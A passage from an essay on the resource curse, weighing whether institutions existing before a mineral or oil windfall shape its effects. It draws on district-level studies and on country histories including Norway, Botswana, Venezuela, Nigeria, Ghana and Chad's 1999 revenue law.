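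On average, mining made districts richer and more violent. When mineral prices were low, districts with mines were 16 per cent brighter at night than similar districts without them, which corresponds to about 5 per cent more GDP, and their chance of conflict was 7.9 percentage points higher. When prices were high, they were 48 per cent brighter and their chance of conflict was 14.4 points higher.

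Mining brought more development and less additional conflict in countries with better institutions. This held for two ratings of institutions. One covers constraints on the executive, and the other covers corruption, law and order, and the bureaucracy. The two ratings are almost unrelated in sub-Saharan Africa (a correlation of 0.04), so their effects are easier to tell apart than those of most institutions. Gambia, for example, scored low on constraints but fairly well on administration, while Liberia had stronger constraints and a weaker administration. The same pattern with both ratings suggests that executive constraints and administrative capacity may each help.

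When the price of a district's minerals went from low to high, development and conflict both increased, but Hodler and colleagues found no systematic relation between these increases and institutional quality. They suggest that people choose between productive work and grabbing rents based on lasting opportunities, such as a new mine, and do not switch whenever prices change. They conclude that institutional safeguards matter most in countries that are starting to extract resources and may matter less during price booms.

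Their evidence for this advice is indirect. They rated each country's institutions one year before each outcome, when some of its mines may already have been operating for decades, so the study does not show what institutions were like before mining began. It also compares districts with and without mines instead of following districts as mines open. The forest can match districts only on characteristics the researchers measured, and for some types of district they found few suitable comparisons, so the method had to extrapolate. Brightness may also be misleading, since better-governed countries may have better electricity grids, so the same rise in income could produce more light there.

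### From towns to national governments

These studies may understate what a windfall does to a country whose president is unsupervised. A mayor cannot rewrite the constitution, cancel an election or send in the army, and even a badly run Brazilian town has federal auditors and national courts above it. The studies also miss effects that reach every district equally. If a government used mining revenue to build up its secret police, people in districts with and without mines would all be less free, and a comparison between districts would show no difference.

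The studies support the conditioning claim more than the delay claim. None follows local institutions from before the windfall to see whether the money weakened them or stopped new ones from forming. Caselli and Michaels report that oil towns did not offset their royalties with tax cuts, which is some evidence against the idea that oil destroys existing taxes. But local taxes supply only about 6 per cent of revenue in Brazil's smaller municipalities, so mayors had little tax to cut.

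Brazil's federal government could also change the rules for municipalities during the windfall. In 2013 it required them to spend oil royalties on education and health, which took away most of the mayors' discretion. No higher authority can impose such a rule on a national government. Bhavnani and colleagues end their data in 2012 because of the 2013 law, and they plan to use later elections to check whether royalties stopped helping incumbents once mayors lost that discretion.

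## Norway, Botswana and other country histories

A national government writes its own rules for a windfall, and historians can often find out who wrote them and what those people knew at the time, which regressions rarely include. But countries differ in many ways at once, so their histories are better for showing how something happened than for measuring what caused it.

### Norway: waterfalls, then oil, then the fund

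Norway's first struggle with foreign companies over a natural resource was about waterfalls. In 1906, a year after independence, parliament passed a temporary law, the "Panic Act", to stop foreigners from taking over rivers that could generate electricity. According to *Energy Policy in Norway* (1983), years of legal and political argument followed before parliament passed the Concession Act of 1917, which still governed hydropower in the 1980s with only minor amendments.

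Industriminne's *An active state*, a history of the government's part in Norwegian oil, explains that Norway's offshore licensing rules of 1965 built on its hydropower laws. A company could explore and produce for a fixed period, after which its rights went back to the state. Esso and Shell were used to Middle Eastern concessions, which made them owners of the oil.

| | Norway | Year |
|---|---|---|
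| General institutions | Constitution and parliament; independence | 1814; 1905 |
| Earlier resource rules | Hydropower concession laws | 1906, 1917 |
| Windfall rules | State ownership of offshore resources; licensing | 1963; 1965 |
| Discovery | Ekofisk field | 1969 |
| First production | Ekofisk field | 1971 |
| Windfall rules | Principles for oil policy; state oil company | 1971; 1972 |
| First large revenue | Taxes and royalties | Late 1970s |
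| Windfall rules | Fund law; first deposit; spending rule | 1990; 1996; 2001 |

When Norway claimed the seabed in 1963, few people expected it to be worth much. In 1958 the national geological survey had dismissed the possibility of finding oil there, according to Norsk Petroleum's *Norway’s petroleum history*. In 1962 Phillips Petroleum offered $160,000 a month for permission to explore the whole Norwegian part of the North Sea. The government refused to give one company the whole area, and in 1965 it issued 22 licences covering 78 blocks.

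Norway's early licences were generous. *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen 2025) describes how officials worked out the terms in close contact with the oil companies and the British government, and licensed large areas to attract investment. Phillips found Ekofisk under one of these licences. The state later began to take a share in each new licence, but it got no share of Ekofisk.

The discovery changed policy. In 1971 parliament unanimously adopted a programme of "national control", including ten principles that Gassco, the state gas pipeline operator, calls the ten oil commandments. In June 1972 it voted to create a petroleum directorate and Statoil, a state oil company. From 1973, Statoil normally took half of every new licence. The 1963 law made this easier because it had already reserved the state's right to participate in production. Norway therefore settled who owned the oil and left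 room for state participation before anyone knew how much there was, decided how to run the industry after the discovery, and decided how to save the money much later.

The civil service was competent but knew little about oil. Thomassen writes that the office that handled licences had a handful of staff before Ekofisk and about twenty afterwards, most of them lawyers fresh from university. Its first petroleum geologist was Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi who had moved to Norway in 1968 to get better medical treatment for his son and had gone to the ministry to ask for work. In 1972 he and a colleague spent a week in a cabin on the coast drafting the proposal for Statoil. Another Iraqi, Hasan Zakariya, who had run OPEC's legal section, recommended that the state take at least 51 per cent of each new licence.

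Zakariya saw shared ownership as a step towards full national control, but Norwegian officials liked it because private partners in every licence would limit the state company's power. Thomassen cannot tell whether policy would have been different without the two Iraqis, because leading Labour politicians already wanted an active state oil company. But the episode suggests that Norway's administration did not need much oil expertise beforehand, as long as it could find good advice and judge it.

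Norway was less careful with the money. In the mid-1970s, its governments borrowed abroad against future oil income and spent heavily to protect jobs, and in 1978 they froze wages and prices to control costs. *Learning by Failing* traces the oil fund to failures like these. In 1983, a government committee proposed saving oil revenue and spending only the real return, according to *The history*, a timeline by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but it stayed empty until 1996 because the government had no budget surplus to put into it.

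### Wealth and discipline in Norway

Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) credits Norway's institutions with containing rent-seeking and allowing politicians to correct their mistakes. But she also emphasises that Norway was already rich. In a passage that Bhavnani and colleagues quote, she writes that the government "felt no strong need for a qualitatively new revenue base". A country that already has good schools and hospitals loses little by putting money into a fund, but a country without them may do better to spend more of it at once. Norway's patience is therefore partly a result of its wealth and is not always a model for others.

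Norwegians have argued since 2025 about whether the fund is weakening the discipline that created it. That year the economist Martin Bech Holte published *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), which blames easy access to the fund's money for wasteful public spending and weak productivity growth.

Norway's spending rule lets withdrawals grow with the fund. According to Norsk Petroleum's *Management of revenues*, the rule limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected real return, which the government now puts at 3 per cent a year. The fund grew from about 8,256 billion kroner at the start of 2019 to 19,755 billion at the start of 2025, so 3 per cent of it rose from 248 billion to 593 billion. A government could therefore more than double its withdrawals over those six years without breaking the rule. Little of the fund's growth came from new oil money, so the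 fund has itself become a source of windfalls. In 2024, deposits accounted for about a tenth of the increase, and investment returns and a weaker krone accounted for the rest.

However, the government tightened the limit on spending from the fund in 2017, when it lowered its estimate of the fund's return from 4 to 3 per cent. Productivity growth has also slowed in rich countries without an oil fund, so the fund may not have caused Norway's slowdown. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive fifty years of oil, but weaker evidence that the money leaves a government's habits unchanged.

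### Botswana: checks on leaders, borrowed administrators

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) reports that the country then had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates, and that British grants paid for half of government spending. From 1965 to 1998, its income per person grew by 7.7 per cent a year, faster than any other country's.

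| | Botswana | Year |
|---|---|---|
| General institutions | Chiefs' assemblies | Before British rule began in 1885 |
| General institutions | First national election; independence | 1965; 1966 |
| Windfall rules | Mineral rights pass from tribes to the state | 1967 |
| Discovery | Orapa diamond mine | 1967 |
| First production | Orapa diamond mine | 1971 |
| Windfall rules | New contract with De Beers | 1975 |
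| First large revenue | Diamond profits and taxes | Mid-1970s |
| Windfall rules | Savings fund (the Pula Fund) | 1994 |

Acemoglu and colleagues trace this success partly to the Tswana tribes, who have long dominated the country. Each chief governed with a *kgotla*, an assembly of adult men that discussed public business and served as a court. It only advised the chief, but ordinary men could criticise him there. Britain took the territory mainly to keep out Germany and the Boers, and its high commissioner wanted to do "as little in the way of administration or settlement as possible". The assemblies therefore survived colonial rule.

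At independence, Botswana had some checks on its leaders but almost no administrative capacity of its own. Only a quarter of its 1,023 civil servants in 1965 were citizens. Most new African governments quickly replaced foreign officials with their own people, but Botswana kept its foreign officials until it had trained enough successors, and also relied heavily on international advisers. Its history suggests that a country can rely on foreign administrators at first and build its own capacity later, partly with the windfall, though a tradition of holding leaders to account would be much harder to bring in from abroad.

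The law on mineral rights may have mattered more than the assemblies. Before 1967, minerals belonged to the tribe on whose land they lay. The main diamond mines turned out to be on the land of the Bangwato, whose hereditary leader, Seretse Khama, was now president. His government transferred all mineral rights to the state. Acemoglu and colleagues think it plausible that the tribes would otherwise have fought over the diamonds.

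Khama and the diamond company De Beers probably knew before independence roughly where the diamonds were. But no tribe was receiving diamond income yet, so nobody had to give any up. The first contract with De Beers also included a renegotiation clause, which the government used in 1975, once the mines had proved very productive, to obtain half the profits. Like Norway's right to participate, the clause was an early rule that allowed a later government to act on better information.

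Botswana had no savings fund during its fastest growth, but its governments still saved. When the country could not sell any diamonds for six months in the early 1980s, the government did not cut spending.

### Doubts about the Botswana story

Checks on leaders are only part of Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation. Up to two-thirds of early National Assembly members owned medium or large herds of cattle, so they gained personally from secure property and good roads. Khama's party also included most of the chiefs, and such a secure elite had little to fear from economic change. By the mid-1970s, however, diamonds brought in far more than cattle, and self-interest could have led the same politicians to seize the revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues think inherited constraints helped prevent this.

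Some scholars doubt that the constraints were strong. Some regard the modern *kgotla* as merely approving decisions that the government has already made. The political scientist Kenneth Good describes the state as having "soft authoritarian" tendencies, and it has treated the San minority harshly. Khama stripped the chiefs of most of their powers, and laws of 1965 and 1970 allowed the president to remove them, so it is odd to credit Tswana institutions with restraining him.

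The statistical evidence on Botswana measures its institutions after the diamond windfall began. Acemoglu and colleagues show that Botswana's income in 1995 was close to what its protection of property would predict, and they infer that its success was not simply a result of its diamonds. But their ratings of property protection cover 1985 to 1995, when diamonds had been funding the state for at least a decade. They also argue that diamonds strengthened the institutions, because every group received a share and none wanted to risk losing it.

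The comparison between Botswana and Lesotho is more helpful. Lesotho's people share the culture and early political traditions of the Tswana, but nineteenth-century wars and British rule left Lesotho with a paramount chief who faced far fewer limits. After independence, its ruling party lost an election and kept power through a coup. This supports the idea that inherited checks matter for politics. But Lesotho had no diamond industry on Botswana's scale, so the comparison cannot show how those checks change the effects of a windfall.

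The recent diamond slump has tested Botswana's institutions further. Demand for natural stones has fallen since 2023, partly because laboratory-grown ones have become cheap, and the economy shrank in 2024. The ruling party had won every election since 1965, so nobody could be sure that it would hand over control of the diamonds if it lost. Voters removed it in October 2024, and the president conceded and left office.

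Botswana's government had used up much of its savings by August 2025, when the new president, Duma Boko, declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicines. The country's institutions seem to have prevented a struggle over its diamonds, but in nearly sixty years they did not end the economy's dependence on diamonds.

### Two Boer republics and their farm maps

In the second half of the nineteenth century, Boer settlers governed two neighbouring republics in southern Africa that shared a history and culture. One, the South African Republic, also called the Transvaal, found enormous gold deposits. King's Collections' *The Transvaal* describes how this poor, thinly populated state became a centre of industrial capitalism within a decade.

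| | South African Republic | Orange Free State |
|---|---|---|
| General institutions | Independent from 1852; weaker administration | Independent from 1854; stronger administration |
| Discovery | Witwatersrand gold, 1886 | Nothing comparable |
| First large revenue | Late 1880s | None |
| Windfall rules | Gold laws and state-granted monopolies, 1880s | None needed |
| End of independence | War with Britain, 1899–1902 | War with Britain, 1899–1902 |

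*Which comes first* treats the two republics as a historical experiment. Nobody rated the quality of governments in the 1880s, so the study measures institutions before the gold finds by the accuracy of boundaries on maps. A state needs surveyors, a land registry and some control over the countryside to record farm boundaries. A state with inaccurate maps probably lacks these, and its courts will struggle to settle land disputes.

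The study compares shapes using *Procrustes analysis*. The researcher takes two outlines of the same farm, such as one from an old map and one from a reliable survey, and matches up their corners. She moves one outline until the centres coincide, then resizes and turns it until the corners are as close together as possible. The remaining distance between the corners is the error in shape. A square farm drawn as a long rectangle would have a large error. The standard method does not measure position, so a perfect square drawn in the wrong place would have no error.

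*De jure property rights and state capacity* (Dimitruk, Du Plessis and Du Plessis, 2021) finds that farm maps in the South African Republic tended to be less accurate than those in the Orange Free State, and attributes this to lower administrative capacity. It also examines military maps from a different administration and finds evidence that the costs left by earlier governments limited later attempts to record property accurately. This supports part of the delay claim by suggesting that administrative weakness is hard to repair. But the obstacle in this case was bad records, which would have existed without any gold.

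*Which comes first* concludes that gold brought a resource curse on the South African Republic because its institutions were weak. The paper's measure describes the state before the windfall, which is a great advantage. The comparison between the republics is less suitable because only one had a windfall.

| | Gold | No gold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker administration | South African Republic | No case |
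| Stronger administration | No case | Orange Free State |

If the South African Republic developed badly, the cause could be the gold, the weak administration, or the combination of the two. The claim that a windfall's effect depends on existing institutions is about the combination. To test it, a researcher would need at least one well-governed republic with gold and one badly governed republic without gold.

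Britain also ended the experiment early. The new wealth threatened British power in the region, and in 1895 an agent of Cecil Rhodes's company led a failed armed raid on the Transvaal. After the war of 1899 to 1902, both republics became British colonies, as the Library of Congress' *The Rise and Fall of the Orange Free State and Transvaal in Southern Africa* (2018) recounts. The Orange Free State lost its independence even though it had better maps and no gold.

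### Oil and state-building in Venezuela and Nigeria

Venezuela and Nigeria both began exporting oil while their states were still taking shape.

| | Venezuela | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| General institutions | Independent since 1811, but regional strongmen held much of the power | British colony until 1960; strong regional governments |
| Discovery | 1914 | 1956 |
| First exports | 1917 | 1958 |
| First large revenue | 1920s | Early 1970s |
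| Rules on ownership and licences | State ownership of minerals, 1829; oil law, 1922 | Federal ownership of oil, 1969 |
| Savings rules | Investment fund, 1974 | Oil savings account, 2004; fund law, 2011 |

Karl bases much of her argument about timing on Venezuela. When the country began exporting oil in 1917, the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez was still bringing the regions under central control, and oil money helped him pay for the army and officials he needed. Lawyers for the oil companies helped draft the 1922 oil law. Like other oil states, Venezuela later learned to bargain with the companies but did not learn to tax its own citizens. Karl argues that the elected governments after 1958 inherited this state and kept the peace between parties, businesses and unions by giving each of them oil money.

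When oil prices quadrupled, Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, created a fund to keep part of the revenue out of the domestic economy, sixteen years before Norway created its own. But the government soon used the fund to finance state industries, and the country also borrowed heavily abroad. Nobody had both the power and the desire to make the president respect the fund's purpose.

Some of the history fits Karl's account less well. The Venezuelan state had owned the country's minerals since 1829, so early public ownership did not protect Venezuela as it may have protected Botswana. Venezuela also became the richest country in Latin America, and it remained a democracy in the 1970s while most of South America was under military rule. Its long economic decline began only around 1980, so if the early arrival of oil caused it, the effect appeared some sixty years after the first oil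 exports. Debt and falling oil prices are more immediate causes, although a state with a better tax system might have coped with them more easily.

Nigeria's central problem was who would get the oil money. At independence, the regional governments relied largely on taxes on export crops, such as cocoa and groundnuts, and the constitution gave each region half of the mineral revenue from its territory. In 1967, after two military coups and massacres of Igbo people in the north, the Eastern Region, which contained much of the country's oil, declared independence as Biafra. The federal government took ownership of all oil by decree in 1969, during the civil war, which it won in 1970. When oil prices rose in 1973, the money went to a military government that neither a legislature nor the regions could restrain.

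Oil gave people more reason to fight Nigeria's civil war, but it was still a small part of government revenue when the political crisis began, so it was probably not the original cause. Botswana and Nigeria both transferred control over minerals to the central government in the late 1960s, Botswana by an ordinary law before the money arrived and Nigeria in the middle of the war. This favours settling ownership early. But Botswana had about 600,000 people and tribes with a history of cooperation, while Nigeria had around fifty million people and regional parties that already distrusted each other, so a law like Botswana's might not have held in Nigeria.

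### Britain saved nothing, and Alaska saved late

Strong general institutions are not enough to make a country save its windfall. Britain had such institutions but, unlike Norway, did not set up a national oil fund, even though the two countries share the North Sea and their governments used similar licensing systems in the 1960s and 1970s.

| | Britain | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| General institutions | Parliament, courts and tax offices long before oil | US territory with federal courts; state from 1959 |
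| Discovery | Gas, 1965; large oil fields from 1970 | Swanson River, 1957; Prudhoe Bay, 1968 |
| First large revenue | About 1980 | Lease sale, 1969; pipeline oil from 1977 |
| Windfall rules | Licensing law, 1964; special oil tax, 1975; no national fund | Permanent Fund, 1976; first dividend, 1982 |

British ministers considered a fund for oil revenue in the 1970s but left the money in the general budget, where it helped to pay for public spending and lower tax rates. Revenue peaked at around £12 billion in the mid-1980s. Unlike Norway, Britain has no identifiable, lasting stock of savings from it. Britain did not necessarily waste the money, because a government that uses oil revenue to borrow less also leaves future taxpayers better off, and some of the spending may have been worthwhile.

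Population could also explain the difference. Britain had about fourteen times as many people as Norway, so the same field would have brought in about a fourteenth as much per person. British oil revenue was small enough to be absorbed into the ordinary budget, while Norway's would have overwhelmed its economy if the government had spent it all at home.

The Shetland Islands, where much of Britain's oil came ashore, did create a fund. A 1974 law gave the local council powers to bargain with the oil companies and put money into a reserve, and the council set up a charitable trust in 1976, two years before the first oil reached Shetland's terminal. Shetland had the same courts and parliament as the rest of Britain, so those cannot explain why it saved. The 1974 law, the small population and fear of what would happen when the oil ran out are more likely explanations.

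Alaska created its oil fund only after spending an earlier windfall. In 1969 the state sold leases at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many residents felt they had little to show for it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment.

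Whether Alaska set its rules before its windfall depends on which payment counts as the start. Alaska created its fund seven years after the lease sale but a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay. Supporters of the early-rules claim can point out that voters protected the money before most of it arrived. But the voters acted because they had already watched politicians spend a large payment, so Alaska's experience is closer to Norway's than to careful planning from the start.

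Alaska's savings rule, written before most of the revenue arrived, has held only in part. The principal is still intact, but the legislature may spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary vote, and since 2018 it has used them to pay for much of the state budget. That has turned the dividend for residents into a yearly political fight. In 1980, once the revenue was flowing, the state also abolished its income tax, which had been its main tax on residents, and every attempt to bring it back has failed.

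### What a handful of matched cases can establish

Norway and Nigeria differ in wealth, population and timing as well as in institutions. If Norway scores 10 points higher on some measure of success, and each of these differences explains part of the gap, the comparison would look the same whether institutions accounted for 9 of the points or for 1. Adding more countries helps only if they make it possible to separate these causes.

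| | Rich before the windfall | Population in 1975 | Statehood before discovery | Strong checks on rulers | Large, lasting savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | 4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alaska | Yes | 0.4 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Botswana | No | 0.8 million | Just | Fairly | Yes, until recently |
| Britain | Yes | 56 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | No | 13 million | Yes | No | No |
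| Nigeria | No | Over 60 million | No | No | No |

With only six cases, the choice of countries can determine which cause looks decisive. In these six, a small population predicts saving better than checks on rulers do, since all three places with fewer than five million people saved and none of the larger ones did. The pattern is plausible because a small population receives more money per person and cannot easily spend it all at once. But adding Equatorial Guinea breaks it. That country had well under a million people when its oil boom began in the 1990s, and its ruling family took much of the money for itself.

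A single well-documented country history can refute a claim that something is always necessary or always sufficient, though it cannot measure how much that thing usually helps. Norway shows that a country can succeed without having a fund before the revenue comes, and Botswana shows that it can succeed without being rich or having a fully trained civil service. Britain shows that strong general institutions do not always lead to a fund, and Venezuela shows that an early fund and long-standing public ownership of minerals do not guarantee success.

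Country histories can also show a process that yearly scores would miss. Norway overspent in the 1970s and Alaska in the early 1970s, and both then changed their rules. In both places, voters and legislators could see what had gone wrong and had the power to fix it. Venezuela had elections too, but its presidents controlled so much of the money that a bad decision was harder to stop or reverse. If outcomes depend on the ability to correct mistakes, good general institutions are valuable before a windfall even when nobody yet knows which windfall rules to write.

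This explanation comes from these cases, so it needs testing on others. None of the six histories covers a country that had weak checks on its rulers and passed a detailed law on saving and spending before it had any oil revenue. Chad came close. Ghana and Guyana also legislated early, but they had stronger checks on their governments than Chad did.

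## Spending and lawmaking between discovery and revenue

A government may change its behaviour as soon as a company announces an oil find, years before the revenue arrives. It can borrow against the find, and voters begin to expect a share. Parliament can also use those years to write rules for the money, as it should according to the early-rules claim.

### Growth after giant discoveries

*Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (Cust and Mihalyi, 2017) uses the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts to estimate how a country would have done if it had handled a discovery well. Each year the IMF forecasts countries' growth over the next five years. If it predicts 5.1 per cent a year and a country grows by 4.7 per cent, growth has fallen short by 0.4 percentage points.

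The study covers giant discoveries between 1988 and 2010, meaning fields with at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. For each country, it compares forecasts made within two years of a discovery with those made at other times, so a forecaster who is always too hopeful about a country doesn't affect the result.

| Giant discoveries | Actual growth minus forecast, points a year |
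|---|---|
| All countries | −0.83 |
| Countries with weak executive constraints in 1980 | −1.35 |
| Countries with stronger constraints in 1980 | −0.37, not significant |
| Largest ("super-giant") fields only | −1.77, at the 10 per cent level |

If an economy that the IMF expected to grow by 6 per cent a year fell short by 1.35 percentage points each year, it would be about 6 per cent smaller after five years than forecast. Cust and Mihalyi call this shortfall the *presource curse*, a term that the energy reporter Leigh Elston had used about Mozambique.

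Across all countries, actual growth hardly changed after a discovery, so the typical country fell short of its forecast because it missed out on a gain, not because its growth fell. In countries with weak constraints, growth did fall, by about 0.8 points a year, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Over periods of fifteen years or more, Cust and Mihalyi found no lasting effect in either group.

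The forecasts may also be at fault. Cust and Mihalyi reply that if analysts were just too optimistic about big discoveries, they would be so everywhere, but growth kept pace with forecasts where constraints were stronger. However, badly governed countries may take longer to develop their fields. A forecaster who assumed the same schedule everywhere would then make larger errors in those countries, even if their governments did nothing rash.

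As a test of the conditioning claim, the study has the same weakness as Cassidy's. The gap between the two groups is about one point, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the true effects were equal. When Cust and Mihalyi used the full scale from 1 to 7 instead of dividing countries at 4, the difference was not significant. Their scores date from 1980, before any discovery in the study but long after countries such as Algeria began exporting oil. They also place Colombia in the weak group, although Masi and Ricciuti counted it as one of only two strong democracies.

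First discoveries are more relevant to the order of events. In countries with weak constraints, growth after the first giant discovery fell short of forecasts by 2.6 percentage points a year. The paper says that a first discovery also reduces actual growth, but its estimates show a small rise that could be due to chance. The main problem for countries making their first discovery seems to have been that growth fell short of expectations.

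### Borrowing against oil in the ground

After a discovery, a country that will be richer in ten years can reasonably borrow to build roads now. L'Huillier, Simon and Shakhnov (2025), in *Short-Run and Long-Run News*, studied giant discoveries in up to 180 countries and found that countries typically borrow more from abroad, and invest more, before production starts. These increases come almost at once after oil discoveries but take about four years after mineral discoveries, probably because mines take a median of 11 years to open, roughly twice as long as oilfields, and lenders are reluctant to accept such distant income as security.

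The income may come late or be smaller than the government planned for. Mihalyi and Scurfield (2020) followed 12 African countries that made their first major discoveries after 2001, in *How Did Africa's Prospective Petroleum Producers Fall Victim to the Presource Curse?* A third of the countries turned out to have no oil or gas worth producing. In the rest, the wait from discovery to production was on average 73 per cent longer than first forecast. In the six countries with comparable figures, revenue was 63 per cent lower than first forecast.

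Suppose a government expects $500 million of oil revenue a year, starting in six years. Until then it borrows $300 million a year at 8 per cent and adds the unpaid interest to the debt. If the oil arrives on time, the government owes $2.2 billion, and interest takes about a third of its oil revenue. If the oil takes ten years and brings in 63 per cent less, the debt grows to $3 billion even if the government stops borrowing after the sixth year. Interest is then $240 million a year, which is more than the $185 million of oil revenue.

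Ghana found its first large oil field in 2007 and began producing in December 2010. Its economy had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, and President John Kufuor said that with oil "we are going to fly". Government oil revenue between 2011 and 2018 was less than half of what the World Bank had projected, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Africa's New Oil and Gas Producers Must Prepare for More Disappointment*. The institute attributes the shortfall to lower production, higher costs and weak tax rules. Meanwhile, the government had raised public pay, and in the election year of 2012 its deficit exceeded a tenth of GDP. Growth dropped below 4 per cent between 2014 and 2016, and in December 2022 Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign creditors. The 2014 fall in the oil price and the pandemic contributed, but Ghana was more exposed to both because it had borrowed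 so much.

Public expectations can be far too high even when a field is large. Cust and Mihalyi cite an estimate that a discovery of 500 million barrels, spread over twenty years of production, might bring in about $30 for each Ghanaian. Lenders can be overly optimistic too. Cust and Mihalyi found that investors rate a government as safer when the IMF raises its growth forecast, even after accounting for the country's actual growth. An overly optimistic forecast may therefore make borrowing cheaper just when a government should be cautious.

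Companies discovered huge gas fields off Mozambique in 2009 and 2010. In 2013 and 2014, officials arranged about $2 billion of state-backed loans for three companies that were supposed to fish for tuna and guard the coast. The officials hid more than half of this debt from parliament and the IMF. When the hidden debt became public in 2016, donors suspended their support and the country defaulted. Exports from the new offshore fields did not begin until late 2022. A savings law would not have prevented this, because the loans involved no gas revenue. Mozambique's constitution already required parliament to approve such guarantees, and the officials ignored it.

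Tanzania found gas nearby in 2010 and avoided this outcome. It kept its debt low and passed a law limiting its budget, and its growth rose from 6 to 7 per cent. Its gas is still undeveloped, so it was right to be cautious.

### Brazilian towns that waited for royalties

Between 2000 and 2017, oil companies announced major discoveries off the coasts of 48 Brazilian municipalities. In *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, Katovich applied the royalty formula to a standard production schedule to estimate how much each municipality could expect. Only 18 had received at least half of that amount by 2017.

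He then divided the towns by whether they received more than 40 per cent of the expected growth in revenue. He compared both groups with towns where companies had drilled offshore but announced no major discovery.

| Effect ten years after the first announcement, per person | Most or some of the money came | Little or none came |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | +88% | −45% |
| Total spending | +25% | −39% |
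| Education spending | +37% | −40% |
| Health spending | +42% | −30% |

Education and health services got worse in both groups, as measured by indices of results such as test scores and infant deaths. In the towns that received royalties, the decline matches the "missing money" that Caselli and Michaels found. The decline in the other towns is harder to explain, because they ended up with less revenue than places that had never expected any.

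Overspending cannot be the reason, since Katovich finds no sign that towns spent more in anticipation of royalties. He suggests that a national law passed in 2000, which limits municipal spending and debt, may have kept them from doing so. If so, a rule written before most of the discoveries worked. But the federal government backed that rule, and Katovich notes that its limits do not constrain most towns.

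His explanation is political. Announcements attracted less-educated candidates, and incumbents lost more often when royalties fell short, which may have disrupted services. Politics probably explains only part of the decline, because some of the lost revenue came from state and federal transfers that depend on the numbers of residents and pupils. A change of mayor would hardly affect those numbers within a few years. People may have been leaving these towns for other reasons.

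### Votes before the first barrel

Companies found oil in western Uganda in 2006. *Oil discoveries and political windfalls* (Paler, Springman and colleagues, 2023) compares parishes within 100 kilometres of a discovery with parishes 100 to 200 kilometres away. Between the elections of 2006 and 2011, President Yoweri Museveni's margin improved by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more in the nearby parishes. The gain was largest where he had previously won 40 to 60 per cent of the vote, and he lost ground in opposition parishes.

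Public spending had not risen near the discoveries, but newspapers reported more campaign promises there, and survey respondents expected more from the government. These findings don't fit well with Robinson and colleagues' model, in which voters ignore promises of future money. Paler and colleagues think some voters may have backed Museveni to be on his side when the revenue arrived.

A gain of one or two points in one region would rarely decide an election. It matters mainly because a country writes its oil laws during these years, and a president who is becoming more popular has less reason to accept limits. This suggests that the obstacle in the delay claim can appear soon after a discovery. In Wiens's theory it appears later, because it depends on the state relying on the revenue. Uganda is a weak test of this, though, because parliament had already abolished presidential term limits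 in 2005.

### Chad: a law in exchange for a pipeline

Geologists had confirmed oil in southern Chad by 1975, but civil war and low prices delayed its development. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) notes that power in Chad had only ever changed hands by force. The country is landlocked, so exporting the oil required a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon. The oil companies and their banks would not proceed without an international development lender. This gave the World Bank great influence, although it and its affiliates were to supply only about 9 per cent of the planned cost.

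The Bank made its support conditional on a law about how Chad would use the money. Chad passed this law in 1999, four years before its first oil. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) sets out the terms. Companies would pay royalties and dividends into an account in London, and Chad would divide each $100 million of royalties like this:

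| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Priority sectors, such as health, education and transport | $72 million |
| General budget | $13.5 million |
| Savings fund for future generations | $10 million |
| Oil-producing region | $4.5 million |

A committee of five state members and four civil society members had to approve the spending, but it could not enforce its decisions. The law also had gaps. In 2000 the companies paid the government an initial bonus of $25 million, and the government spent much of it on military equipment. This did not break the agreement, which did not mention bonuses.

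Oil began to flow in July 2003, ahead of schedule, and the price then rose sharply. Chad's government revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, nearly 90 per cent of it from oil. President Idriss Déby was also fighting to stay in power. The war in Darfur spread across the border, the presidential guard mutinied in 2004, and rebels nearly overthrew him in 2006 and 2008.

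In early 2005 his government asked the Bank to agree to changes in the law, but the Bank urged it to give the arrangements more time. On 29 December, Chad changed the law anyway. It abolished the savings fund, spent the $36 million in it, and added security to the list of priority sectors. The government said the national assembly had acted at the request of civil society groups, but the evaluators found that the government's earlier letters to the Bank did not support this.

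A week later the Bank suspended its lending to Chad and froze the London account. The companies then temporarily stopped paying into the account, at Chad's request and with the lenders' permission. One person told the evaluators that the lockbox meant to protect the revenue had proved flimsy.

In July 2006 the two sides made a new agreement, in which the Bank accepted the loss of the savings fund and Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its whole budget on priority sectors, not including security. It spent about 58 per cent on them in 2007, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. Chad had also found another partner in China's national oil company, which bought exploration rights there in January 2007, according to the International Crisis Group. In September 2008, at the Bank's request, Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the programme, equal to about twelve days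 of government revenue, and the Bank withdrew.

The Bank's evaluators conclude that the programme failed mainly because the government lacked commitment, and that no other design would have met its goals without that commitment. They may have been inclined to blame the borrower because they work for the Bank, but they also criticise the Bank for writing rigid rules that suited much less oil money. They think Chad spent more on priority sectors than it would have without the programme, though it wasted a lot. Some new facilities could not operate because the budget did not cover their running costs.

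Chad's law is the standard example of an early law that failed, but it also shows why people want to legislate early. The World Bank could demand a law in 1999 because Chad needed the Bank's support to get the pipeline. Once the pipeline was built, the Bank's influence depended on small loans to a government that no longer needed them. A law proposed in 2005 would probably not have passed.

### São Tomé: a strict law and no oil

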